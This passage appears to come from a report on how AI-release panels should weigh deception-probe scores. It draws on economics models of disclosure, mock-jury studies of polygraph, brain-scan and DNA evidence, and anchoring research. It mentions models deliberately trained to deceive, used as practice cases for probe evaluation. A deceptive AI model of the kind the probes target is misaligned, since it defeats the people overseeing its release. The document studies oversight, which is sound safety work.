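A panel can also read a signal correctly but still react badly, because members worry about how a mistake will look. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who makes a safe or a risky choice after an algorithm recommends one of them. The person updates their beliefs correctly but suffers an extra personal loss from any mistake made against the recommendation. For example, a judge may fear releasing a defendant whom the algorithm rated as high risk, even when the judge has reassuring information that the algorithm lacks.

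A small extra cost for holding safe systems can be enough to make members release after a clear result. In the probe example where a dangerous release costs 1,000, suppose everyone takes a clear result as a recommendation to release, and members who hold a safe system after one bear an extra cost of 7, perhaps because colleagues blame them for a lost launch. Holding the 865 clear systems then costs members 855 × 12 = 10,260, while releasing them costs 10,000, so they release. The company again pays 10.225 per system. Explaining the error rates again would not help, because every member already knows that a clear result leaves a 1.2% chance of danger.

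McLaughlin and Spiess expect blame to push people towards caution more often than away from it. A doctor who skips a recommended test may face a lawsuit, while an unnecessary test rarely causes an outcry. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In an AI company, the direction of that pressure probably depends on whether members fear the public or the product team more.

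Their model confirms that a recommendation can be worse than none. In some settings, every possible way of giving recommendations leads to worse decisions than leaving people alone. The remedies they discuss are gentler than complete silence:

- The algorithm can give the recommendation that people follow too readily less often.
- It can return a neutral "don't know" when it is unsure, which leaves people free to use what they know.
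- When people see a risk score and infer a recommendation from it, the designer can withhold intermediate scores. These say little about the right choice but still make people afraid to deviate.

In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, withholding a narrow band of scores around the midpoint improves decisions even though it gives decision makers less information. Members of a release panel would still know that silence meant a middling score. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this by assuming that people treat silence as the average score in the band. The method works best when that average doesn't favor either choice.

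A company could instead keep the information intact and reduce the blame, for instance by judging members on their written reasons rather than on whether they agreed with the probe.

### Disagreement about the threshold

Members may want something different from the company. Economists study two ways of handling this: persuasion, where one party chooses what another will learn, and delegation, where one party hands over the decision. Xu (2024) combines them in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. A principal designs an algorithm, sees its prediction, and either decides herself or delegates to an agent who knows something she doesn't but has a different threshold for acting.

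Delegation is strictly better for the principal only if she would make the same choice as the agent whatever the agent's private information is. Suppose a company (the principal) would hold any system with more than a 4.8% chance of danger, and its panel (the agent) would hold any with more than 1%. A clear result has lowered the chance to 1.2%. If the panel's own review is right 75% of the time, it will move the estimate to 3.4% or 0.4%. At 3.4% the panel would hold a system that the company would release, so the company does at least as well by deciding itself. If the review is right 90% of the time, it will move the estimate to 9.5% or 0.1%. The company and panel agree in both cases, so the company gains by delegating.

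Xu also proves that having an algorithm can be worse than having none, even when the principal is free to ignore the agent and act on the prediction herself. For example, suppose half of a set of systems are dangerous. The company considers launching a dangerous system and holding a safe one equally bad, so it wants to hold any system that is more likely dangerous than not. Its panel is more eager to launch and holds a system only if the probability of danger is above 60%. Without a probe, the panel follows its own review, which is right 80% of the time.

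Adding a probe that is right 75% of the time lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 77.5%, even though everyone updates correctly. After a flag, the panel still follows its own review and is right 80% of the time. After a clear result, the chance of danger drops to 25%, and a worrying review raises it only to 57%. The company would hold the system at that point, but the panel releases it. The panel therefore releases every system with a clear result and is right 75% of the time. The company could take the decision back, but without the review it would also be right at most 75% of the time.

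The best algorithm in such a case may give full information about one possibility and less about the other. If a clear result lowered the chance of danger only to 28%, a worrying review would raise it to 61%, and the panel would still act on the review. Xu warns that requiring the most accurate algorithm, or leaving every decision to a human, can therefore backfire. But a company with this problem would usually do better to agree on the threshold with its panel than to make the probe less informative. Xu also leaves open whether people would notice an algorithm strategically withholding information and stop trusting it.

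### When someone chooses what the panel sees

So far, no one has selected the signal. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) study what happens when an interested party decides whether to submit evidence. A defendant accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. Taken at face value, the video suggests innocence, but jurors may also consider what sort of defendant would produce it. If they think a careful criminal would make sure to be filmed, they may take the video as a sign of guilt.

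Evidence thus carries two signals, a face-value signal from its existence and a second signal about the submitter's private knowledge. If the face-value signal is strong enough, the second can't reverse it, so everyone with the evidence submits it and the jury interprets it correctly. If the second signal is stronger, guilty and innocent defendants may have different expectations of how the jury will react, and the jury may be wrong about what each group expects. Although they all reason correctly from their own beliefs, the evidence can move the jury's beliefs away from the truth.

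Bull and Watson measure the danger with a loss ratio. The numerator is how much worse off society could be than if the jury simply saw whether the evidence existed, and the denominator is what the evidence is worth at face value. When private knowledge is strong enough for the evidence to mislead, the worst-case ratio is above 1, so society could lose more than the evidence is worth. A court that wants to guard against the worst case should exclude evidence that is only mildly relevant compared with what the party privately knows. This cautious standard assumes that the parties have no shared experience to coordinate their expectations, which is more plausible for a first-time defendant and jury than for a product team and a panel that meet every few months.

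One of Bull and Watson's examples is a Massachusetts case in which a theatre patron fell on a carpeted stairway. The trial court let her show that two girls had fallen there a few weeks earlier, when the carpet was loose, but she offered no evidence that it was still loose when she fell. The appeal court ruled that the trial court should have excluded the evidence of the earlier accident. In Bull and Watson's stylized version, this evidence can mislead only if the patron has very accurate private knowledge of the carpet's condition.

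A product team that may choose whether to submit a clear probe result is in a similar position. The result has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5 in favour of safety. If the team's private knowledge is independent of the probe's errors, the result can mislead the panel whenever the team might know something with a ratio of 9.5 or more in favour of danger. A team that has worked with a system for months could easily have evidence that strong.

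Courts often can't check whether a document exists, so they can do little about this except exclude the evidence. Where a court can check, Bull and Watson recommend compulsory disclosure. A company can check by running the probe on every system and sending the result straight to whoever should have it. They also find that courts should sometimes admit two documents only as a bundle, because submitting one alone invites suspicion about the other. Their model is therefore a reason to exclude results that a team has picked for itself, but to show all the results that the company can collect automatically.

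### Learning when to show a signal

These models show that withholding can win, but they don't tell a gatekeeper when it will. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, try to learn this from data. Let x stand for everything known about a case before anyone sees the signal. Let r₀(x) be the expected loss when people decide such a case without the signal and r₁(x) the expected loss when they decide with it. The value of showing the signal is

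VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

With no limit on how often the signal may be shown, the best rule is to show it whenever this value, r₀(x) − r₁(x), is positive. If a budget allows showing it in at most a share B of cases, the best rule shows it where the value is highest. Both rules show the signal when the value is at least a threshold λ. This threshold is zero unless the budget would run out first, in which case it is the higher value that uses up the budget exactly.

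The rule is selective disclosure in the strict sense because it depends on x and not on the signal. People who know x therefore learn nothing about the result when it is withheld. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding only intermediate scores, but then people can infer that a missing score was intermediate.

Nobody can watch the same person make the same decision for the first time both with and without the signal, so Giacchetta and colleagues treat the value as a causal effect and estimate it by comparing different people. They need five assumptions, and a company could easily break most of them:

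- Among cases with the same x, whether people saw the signal is as good as random. Staff who show a score only when something else worries them break this assumption, unless x records the worry.
- Every kind of case has some chance of being decided each way. A company that always shows scores for its most capable systems can't learn what its panel would do without them.
- The loss recorded for a decision is the loss that this way of deciding really produces. If members had already heard the score in a corridor, the record of a decision "without the signal" is wrong.
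- A decision depends only on what that person saw in that case. Panel members who talk to each other, or who remember the last false alarm, break this one.
- The people who decide with the signal and those who decide without it come from the same population, and so do the people who will later use the rule.

Errors in the estimates can make the rule do worse than never showing the signal. If ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated value and the rule shows the signal in a share b of cases, the extra loss is at most √b × ε − λb. With ε at 10 percentage points, b at a quarter and λ at zero, the rule could add at most 5 percentage points to the error rate. This bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and a company with few past decisions won't know how large ε is.

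Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the rule on two existing datasets of human decisions. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with or without a machine-learning model's prediction. In the other, they sorted blurred images into 16 categories, with or without a short list of likely answers.

| Accuracy | Emails | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Never show the advice | 79% | 77% |
| Always show it | 76% | 85% |
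| Learned rule, at its best budget | 81% | 86% |

On emails, advice made people less accurate on average, but a rule that showed it only in selected cases made them more accurate than always or never showing it. With larger budgets, the rule showed advice in cases where it did harm, and accuracy fell slightly below that of never showing it. A simpler rule that showed advice on the cases that were hardest for the model never beat showing no advice on emails, so a case's difficulty doesn't indicate whether advice will help.

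Two user studies then tested the learned rule, with 272 people judging emails and 273 judging images. Each person classified 20 items and could get advice on at most 6 or at most 14 of them. For half the participants, the rule determined when the advice appeared, and the other half chose when to ask for it. On images, people under the rule were right 80% of the time, significantly more than the 77% for those who chose. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is no real difference.

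People's reactions to unrequested advice may explain the weaker result. On the emails the rule would have selected, participants followed advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it but only 85% of the time when they hadn't. If everyone in the learned-rule group had accepted the prediction whenever it appeared, their accuracy would have been 85%. But the studies weren't designed to establish that this was the cause. On images, the gap in following advice was small and not significant.

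The user studies compared the learned rule with letting people choose. They had no group that always saw the advice and no group that never saw it, so the evidence that selective disclosure beats always or never showing the advice comes only from the older records. The participants were members of the British public who worked alone on quick tasks and got no feedback. A release panel differs on all of these points, and it makes far fewer decisions.

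### What a laboratory would need

To use the rule, an AI laboratory could build on the trial suggested earlier, in which panel members decide cases with known outcomes and see the score in half of them. It would need a description of each case from before the signal arrived, and would have to choose at random who sees the signal in which case. It would also have to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake. The experiments counted all errors equally, but the theory allows any weights, and a laboratory that cares far more about dangerous releases than about delays would have to specify how much more.

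Real release decisions can't supply this, because there are too few of them and a company may never learn whether a system it held back was dangerous. Practice cases are more promising. The laboratory could mix transcripts from models it had deliberately trained to deceive with transcripts from honest models, and give them to future panel members or to others with similar training. The rule would then work only to the extent that the practice cases resemble the real ones.

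The number of judgements required depends on the size of the effect. To detect a difference as small as the one between 79% and 76% on emails, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a laboratory would need about 3,000 independent judgements with the signal and 3,000 without. That is more than a panel of senior staff could make. But about 50 each way would be enough to detect a fall from 85% to 60%, the harm on unfamiliar cases in the displacement example. A laboratory could run that test in a few days. It would learn whether its signal does serious damage on a kind of case chosen beforehand, but not exactly where to draw the line between showing and withholding it.

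## Whether jurors give forensic evidence too much weight

Courts that exclude polygraph results often assume that jurors would believe them too readily. Psychologists have tested that assumption since at least the 1970s, mostly with mock juries. In a mock-jury study, people read or watch a summary of a trial and then give a verdict. Researchers randomly assign them to versions that differ in one respect, such as whether a polygraph examiner testifies. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in verdicts to the testimony.

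A difference in verdicts shows only that jurors used the testimony, and sound evidence should change some verdicts. To show that jurors gave it too much weight, researchers need to know how much the testimony should have changed their minds, which they usually calculate with Bayes' theorem.

### Setting the benchmark

Researchers compare jurors' estimates of guilt before and after they hear the forensic evidence. They update the first estimate by the likelihood ratio, as for a probe flag, and check the result against the second. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a juror who, after hearing a hesitant eyewitness, puts the odds that the defendant left a bloodstain at 2 to 1. If the defendant's DNA matches the stain and 2% of people would match, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the odds should rise to 100 to 1. In most of the early experiments,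 people's final estimates were well below the calculated ones.

The benchmark has to allow for everything that could produce a match with an innocent person. Thompson and Newman's experiment covered three such causes: coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence. Call their probabilities r, f and u. According to the model in Thompson's slides, *Lay Reactions to Quantitative Statements about the Weight of Forensic Science Evidence*, the probability of a reported match for an innocent person is

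u + (1 − u)[r + (1 − r)f].

The model assumes that a guilty person always matches, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this number.

If a researcher leaves out f and u, the benchmark is too high, and jurors who sensibly allow for mistakes seem to underweight the evidence. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, found this flaw in the early experiments on forensic evidence. Three later experiments included laboratory error, but they asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100%, which leaves little room for overweighting of strong evidence to show. Suppose jurors start at 50% and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the right answer is 99.9%. A juror who treats the evidence as ten times weaker than it is will answer 99%, and one who treats it as ten times stronger will answer 99.99%. Their average is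 about 99.5%, which looks like underweighting even though the two jurors are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions.

Nobody can set a benchmark like this for the polygraph, because experts disagree about how accurate it is. The polygraph experiments can still test the courts' more extreme fear that jurors will simply adopt the polygraph result as their verdict.

### Polygraph evidence

Ann Cavoukian and Ronald Heslegrave published two of the earliest controlled experiments in 1980. In the first, 150 visitors to the Ontario Science Centre read about a real Canadian murder case. The accused had confessed, but a psychologist and a psychiatrist testified that he tended to invent things. One group read only this, and 48% acquitted him. A second group also read that he had passed a polygraph test, and 72% acquitted. A third group read the polygraph evidence and a judge's warning that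 such tests are right about 80% of the time, and 60% acquitted.

So the polygraph mattered, but more than a quarter of those who heard about it without a warning still convicted a man who had passed. It moved the average rating on a seven-point scale of guilt by about one point, still well short of "probably not guilty". That isn't obviously too much weight. If a test is right 80% of the time for both liars and honest people, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of innocence, so someone who thought the chance of guilt was 50% should lower it to 20%. The judge's warning seemed to halve the polygraph's effect on verdicts, but it didn't change the guilt ratings by a statistically significant amount.

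In the second experiment, 250 visitors read about a stabbing outside a Chinese New Year party. A passed polygraph again made the accused seem less guilty, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. This time one group also heard from a critical expert, who said that the test was at best about 80% accurate and probably worse outside the laboratory, and that they should treat the result with scepticism. The expert's testimony eliminated the polygraph's effect on the guilt ratings. The verdicts are harder to interpret, because 86% of the group that heard nothing about a polygraph acquitted, many more than their guilt ratings would suggest. Cavoukian and Heslegrave also wanted to compare the polygraph with an ordinary witness, a friend who testified that the accused had stayed in the car. The comparison failed because the friend's testimony did not help the accused, and they left open whether the polygraph's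 influence was "undue".

Later experiments mostly found weaker effects. In *Polygraph Testimony And Juror Judgments*, Myers and Arbuthnot (1997) showed mock jurors a videotaped rape and murder trial that included evidence from one of two kinds of polygraph test or no polygraph evidence. The control question test compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. The guilty knowledge test checks whether the suspect reacts to details that only the culprit should recognize. Verdicts didn't differ among the three groups, for individual jurors or for whole juries. Jurors tended to rate both kinds of test as less influential than other equally doubtful evidence, such as eyewitness testimony.

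In 2006 Myers, Latter and Abdollahi-Arena compared verdicts after a passed polygraph test, a failed test and no test, and again found no significant difference. Lyle, Karr and Craig (2014) summarized that experiment in *Effects of Media Portrayal on Mock Jurors' Use of Deceptive Polygraph Evidence* and asked whether television had since changed people's attitudes. They gave each of 134 students one of four short cases, with or without a failed polygraph test. The failed test made no significant difference to verdicts in a drink-driving case, a drug-driving case or a vehicular homicide case. In a divorce case set in a fictional television court, 10 of 21 students (48%) found the husband guilty without the polygraph evidence, and 10 of 11 (91%) did with it.

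Lyle and her co-authors suggest that talk shows have taught viewers to trust polygraphs in quarrels about infidelity. That may be right, but the groups were tiny, and testing four cases made a chance difference more likely. With the standard correction for four comparisons, the divorce result just misses significance. Across all the cases, students who voted guilty were more confident if they had read about a failed polygraph test, at 4.1 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3.

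One older experiment points the other way. In 1979 Markwart and Lynch found that a failed polygraph raised guilty verdicts from 12% to 66%, according to Lyle and colleagues. But Lyle and colleagues also report that a *passed* polygraph raised them to 41%, which is so odd that it may be a mistake. Neither figure deserves much weight until someone checks the original study.

In *Expert testimony on the polygraph test* (2010), 190 people read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. Some versions had no polygraph evidence. Others included a polygraph examiner's testimony, either alone or with expert testimony defending the test, attacking it, or both. Readers put the polygraph's accuracy at about 65%. Only those who read the examiner's testimony and the attack on the test, but no defense of it, differed significantly in their judgments of guilt from those who read no polygraph evidence.

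That 65% estimate helps explain why so many experiments find no change in verdicts. A test with 65% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If jurors convict when they are at least 90% sure, a failed test should change the verdicts only of jurors who were already between about 83% and 90% sure. A small experiment with an ambiguous case could easily include no such jurors. The lack of an effect is therefore consistent with jurors weighing the test as their own estimate warrants or ignoring it. It is not consistent with jurors thinking the machine is infallible, because they would then convict after any failed test.

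### Brain scans and AI lie detectors

The best evidence for the courts' fear comes from a newer technology, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in the brain. Some companies have sold it as a lie detector. In an experiment by David McCabe and colleagues, described in Jarrett's (2011) *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*, 330 students at Colorado State University read a two-page summary of the trial of a man accused of killing his estranged wife and her lover. When an expert testified that fMRI showed more activity at the front of the man's brain as he denied the killings, 76% of students considered him guilty. Only 47% to 53% did so when the evidence came from a polygraph or from a camera that measured the temperature of his face, or when there was no lie detection evidence. But when the expert also warned that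 fMRI was unreliable, the share was about the same as in the other groups.

In *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making*, Smethurst, Wilson and Collins (2015) had groups of two to six people discuss an abridged version of the same case. This table shows the share of guilty verdicts.

| | Brain scan | Polygraph | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals before discussion | 33% | 64% | 44% |
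| Group verdict | 17% | 73% | 22% |
| Individuals after discussion | 17% | 64% | 33% |

Here the brain scan produced the fewest guilty verdicts and the polygraph the most. But only 32 students took part, and the differences in individual verdicts before discussion could easily have arisen by chance. The differences in group verdicts look significant only because the analysis counts each group member separately, even though each group reached a single verdict. The experiment is too small to refute McCabe's result, but it is a reason not to rely on that result.

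Experiments on brain images have also produced conflicting results. Smethurst and her co-authors cite a 2008 experiment in which adding a brain image to the testimony raised verdicts of not guilty by reason of insanity from 19% to 37%. But across the four experiments in *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), images had no effect on verdicts or sentences beyond that of an expert's spoken testimony about the brain.

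*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a deception probe, though it isn't a jury study. In it, 373 people acted as judges and decided whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a judgement from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a 100-point scale from a certain lie to a certain truth. Half the participants were told that the detector was right 89% of the time, and the other half were told 54%. They then gave their own answer on the same scale.

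People with the accurate detector had an AUROC of 0.76, but would have had 0.90 if they had copied its answers. Their main mistake was rejecting accusations. They moved their answer an average of 17 points towards "true" when the detector called an account a lie, but only 3 points towards "lie" when it called an account true. They also departed further from accusations that the detector made confidently. This is partly because an answer that starts at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but that also applies to confident judgements that an account was true. People who thought they were better than the detector departed from it more.

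Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and avoid calling someone a liar because of the social consequences. These explanations may not apply to a release panel reading a model's transcripts, and its members may be more suspicious of the model than of a stranger making a car insurance claim. Still, the study is direct evidence that people can give too little weight to an accurate lie detector even when they know how accurate it is. The result was worse in an earlier experiment in the same field, where an algorithm was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it. In another experiment, people who had chosen to see an algorithm's predictions accepted its predictions of lying more often than people who saw them automatically. The email readers in the previous section similarly followed advice more when they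 had asked for it.

### DNA and other matches

Researchers can set a benchmark for how much weight match evidence deserves, and for years they found that jurors gave it less. In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris (2005) found that members of an Illinois jury pool undervalued a DNA match that one person in 40,000 would share by chance. Some ways of explaining the figure made people undervalue the match less without leading them to exaggerate the evidence.

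Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson designed two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with members of a county jury pool in California, to avoid the flaws they had found in earlier work. On average, both samples gave the DNA evidence about the weight that Bayes' theorem required, and their estimates of guilt and their verdicts changed in the right direction when the chance of a false report changed. But people overvalued the match when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match.

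This is the normal situation with modern DNA tests, because coincidental matches are extremely rare and human errors are not. Early on, some experts testified that a false positive was impossible. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken used a Bayesian model in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA* to show why even a small chance of one can matter a great deal. The table applies the formula above, leaving out planted evidence.

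| Chance of a coincidental match | Chance of a false report | Likelihood ratio of a reported match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 976 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50 | 50 |

The chance of a false match is roughly the chance of a coincidence plus the chance of a laboratory mistake, so it is close to whichever is larger. Once a coincidence is much rarer than a mistake, making it a thousand times rarer barely strengthens the evidence. A juror who hears "one in a billion" and forgets about laboratory mistakes could overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of a million.

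The same thing could happen to a release panel. Suppose the staff report that an honest model would produce a score this high only once in a million tests. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that someone ran the probe on the wrong version of the model or mixed up two files, the likelihood ratio of the flag can't be more than about 200. The error rate therefore matters more than the one-in-a-million figure, and the staff have to estimate it from past mistakes rather than calculate it from their test data.

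Jurors don't handle laboratory error consistently. In a 1995 experiment that Kaye and colleagues summarize, people who heard only that the odds of a coincidence were one in a billion convicted twice as often as people who heard a laboratory error rate or a figure that combined the two risks. But when Nance and Morris told some of their jurors about an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it either had no visible effect or made them more willing to convict, even though it should have cut the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to 976. Perhaps those jurors had already assumed that laboratories make mistakes more often than that, and found the figure reassuring. If so, whether an error rate raises or lowers people's trust depends on what rate they expected.

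Kaye and his co-authors ran the most realistic of these experiments. They recruited 480 people who had answered a summons for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, and divided them into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a 70-minute film of a robbery trial, based on a real Connecticut case, and then deliberated. Police had found two hairs in the hood of the robber's discarded sweatshirt. An FBI analyst testified that the defendant's mitochondrial DNA matched the hairs and that the test would exclude 99.98% of white men. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child and identifies people less precisely than the DNA in the cell nucleus. A defence expert answered that the FBI had ignored near matches, and that about 57 white men in the area could have left the hairs.

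The 99.98% figure didn't overwhelm the jurors. Most accepted the defence expert's criticism, and many went further and agreed with the defence lawyer that the match was worthless because so many other men would match too, a mistake sometimes called the defence attorney's fallacy. The expert's figures imply that the match narrowed the field from roughly 29,000 white men in the area to 57, a likelihood ratio of about 500. If the other evidence had made a juror 10% sure that the hairs were the defendant's, the match should have made them about 98% sure.

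Fewer jurors made the opposite mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, by taking the 99.98% as the probability that the hairs were the defendant's. This mistake was very common in Thompson and Newman's experiment.

An average close to the benchmark can hide both mistakes. Thompson's slides break down the answers of the 541 people in his experiment with Newman on DNA and shoeprints. Of those who made only the prosecutor's mistake, 32% convicted, compared with 3% of those who made only the defence mistake and 15% of those who made neither. Such errors partly cancel out across hundreds of participants, but they would not on a release panel of, say, five members if four made the same mistake.

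People also seem to be less swayed by an algorithm's match score than critics feared. In Rogers and Vanderplas's (2023) *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, 569 people read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence was a comparison of bullets. An examiner reported a match, no match or an inconclusive result. Some participants also read that an algorithm had scored the bullets' similarity between 0 and 1, for example 0.989 for the match. When the examiner reported a match, 62% convicted, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after no match. The algorithm made little difference, and people who saw its score didn't seem to anchor their estimates of guilt on it.

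Two features of the experiment limit what this result shows. Almost 90% of participants gave the examiner's comparison one of the two highest ratings for reliability, which left little room for an algorithm to raise the ratings. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment couldn't show whom jurors would believe if the two disagreed. It did show that people can distinguish whether a defendant's gun was used from whether he committed the crime. Participants who acquitted despite a match thought on average that there was a 76% chance the defendant's gun was used, but only a 60% chance that he had committed the crime. Panel members would similarly need to distinguish whether the model lied in a test from whether it is too dangerous to release.

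Runyon (2025), in *AI evidence in jury trials*, warns that jurors are prone to treat AI output as factual. This is the opinion of practitioners, not an experimental result. Much of the concern is that jurors won't recognize fabricated videos, which is a different problem from trusting an accurate classifier too much.

### What the experiments leave out

Several of these studies used students, and most used short written cases. A two-page summary can exaggerate the influence of forensic evidence because it leaves out most of what would compete with it at a trial, as well as long cross-examinations, which could reduce that influence further. Mock jurors may also be less careful than real ones because their verdicts don't send anyone to prison.

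Most participants also decided alone. This may matter less than it seems, because the verdict most jurors favour at first usually prevails (in 90% of cases, according to a figure cited by Smethurst and colleagues). But deliberation can make a shared mistake worse, and panel members who work together every month probably share more assumptions than eight strangers do.

Evidence from real jurors is scarce and hard to interpret. *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* describes interviews after six criminal trials in New South Wales, in which some jurors admitted they had struggled with the DNA evidence but convicted anyway. They may have deferred to an expert they didn't understand, or the rest of the evidence may have been enough to convince them.

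The benchmark also depends on how likely a juror thought guilt was before hearing the evidence. Suppose jurors end up 90% sure of guilt after hearing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. If they began at 10%, they overweighted the evidence, because they should have reached only 69%, but if they began at 50%, they underweighted it, because they should have reached 95%. A researcher who assumes the wrong starting point may therefore mistake one error for the other. Asking jurors for their first estimate avoids the assumption, but people who have just written down a number may be reluctant to move far from it.

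### The courts' reason for exclusion

In *United States v. Alexander* (1975) and in Justice Thomas's opinion in *Scheffer*, judges justified excluding the polygraph partly by the danger that jurors would give it too much weight. Experiments don't support this as a general claim about jurors. Mock jurors usually doubt the polygraph, often give DNA evidence about the right weight or too little, and sometimes dismiss good evidence because of a lawyer's bad argument. The evidence for overweighting is better when nobody criticizes an unfamiliar and impressive technology, as with McCabe's brain scans, or when jurors are given a tiny error rate that leaves out the most likely source of error.

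Both situations could easily arise with a deception probe. The probe is new, its builders may be the only people in the room who understand it, and their measured error rate may not cover mistakes in how they ran it. But someone can supply what is missing. A critical expert cancelled the polygraph's effect in Cavoukian and Heslegrave's second experiment, and a warning did the same for the brain scan. A company could ask someone outside the probe's team to present the case against each score.

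Criticism can lead people to give a score too little weight. In the stabbing case, the critical expert told people that the polygraph was at best 80% accurate, and they then gave it no weight at all, although even a considerably less accurate test would deserve some. But underweighting a score is no worse than never seeing it. Criticism would do more harm than exclusion only if it turned people against whoever had presented the score, so that a reassuring result made them more suspicious. There is a hint of something like this in the transcript experiment with the hostile expert, where the group that heard the polygraph attacked didn't simply return to the judgments of the group that never heard of it.

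None of this affects the other reason for excluding the polygraph, which is that nobody knows how accurate it is. Jurors who guess 65% may be guessing too high or too low, and they can't find out which by reasoning carefully.

The results also apply better to some release decisions than to others. Jurors must be nearly certain of guilt before they convict, and in most of these experiments a failed polygraph wasn't enough to persuade them. A cautious panel must be nearly certain that a system is safe before releasing it, so for the panel a clear result corresponds to a failed polygraph. If panel members behaved like mock jurors, they would rarely make the most damaging mistake in the worked examples, which was releasing a worrying system because of one clear result. But judges tell jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, and a panel with a launch date and no such instruction may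 be easier to persuade.

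## Whether a displayed number distorts professionals' risk decisions

The mock jurors in these experiments mostly heard testimony and chose between two verdicts. Members of a release panel would be professionals doing their usual work. They would see a number and often have to give one of their own, such as a probability of danger. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how a number people have just seen affects the next number they give. More recently, researchers have run trials that showed doctors, judges and admissions officers different numbers as they made decisions.

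### Anchoring

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) recounts that the estimates moved towards the number on the wheel, although everyone could see that it was random. This effect is called anchoring, and the number is the anchor.

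*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 anchoring results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect (Hedges' g) was 0.825, so the two groups' average answers differed by 0.825 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the high anchor will give a higher answer than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if anchoring had no effect. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

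But the size of the effect varied greatly between studies. It was smaller, or disappeared, when people saw the number only incidentally, when it measured a different kind of quantity from the one they were judging, or when it was random. It was also smaller in studies that offered incentives or tried to correct the bias.

Many probes return a score between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability but often isn't one. A panel member who sees 0.93 may write down something close to 93%, even if a flag at that score should only raise the estimate to 67%. The finding about different quantities suggests that the score might influence members' estimates less if the staff reported it on a scale that nobody could mistake for a probability. No one seems to have tested this with probes.

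Anchors also affect legal decisions. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, who mostly had to set damages or prison terms. The effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group that saw no anchor, and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure may be larger because those studies compared high anchors with low ones, which pull in opposite directions. The first is more relevant to a panel deciding whether to see a score at all. Both may be too high, because there were signs of publication bias.

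Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran experiments on legal professionals. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions made clear that the number was random, but those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences. In a second experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Although 79% of them described the result as irrelevant to their decision, it affected their sentences.

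The judges' decisions also moved towards numbers suggested by a computer science student and by a journalist. The more experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their decisions. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary signs that legal expertise makes a difference, so the question isn't settled, but a panel can't assume that its seniority protects it from this bias.

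A company also could not easily pick panel members who resist anchors, because someone who resisted one in a screening test might not resist the next. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most tasks measure an individual's susceptibility very unreliably.

### Why anchors work

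Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the rival explanations have different implications for a panel.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. This explanation fits best when the anchor is obviously wrong and people came up with it themselves. It doesn't explain why people move towards a plausible number that someone else supplied, since they have no reason to adjust away from it.

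According to the selective accessibility theory, people first consider whether the anchor might be correct, which brings to mind facts that support it. Those facts then influence their estimate. If this happens in a release meeting, a high score would lead members to remember the suspicious transcripts and forget the reassuring ones. Correcting the score afterwards would not be enough, because it would already have affected how they saw the rest of the evidence.

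According to the scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe. Some researchers have found that a larger demand for damages increases the award without changing people's judgment of how badly the plaintiff was hurt. So a panel member who wrote 40% instead of 20% after seeing a score might be no more worried than before. The higher number would matter a great deal if the company applied a fixed threshold to it, and much less if members voted on whether to release.

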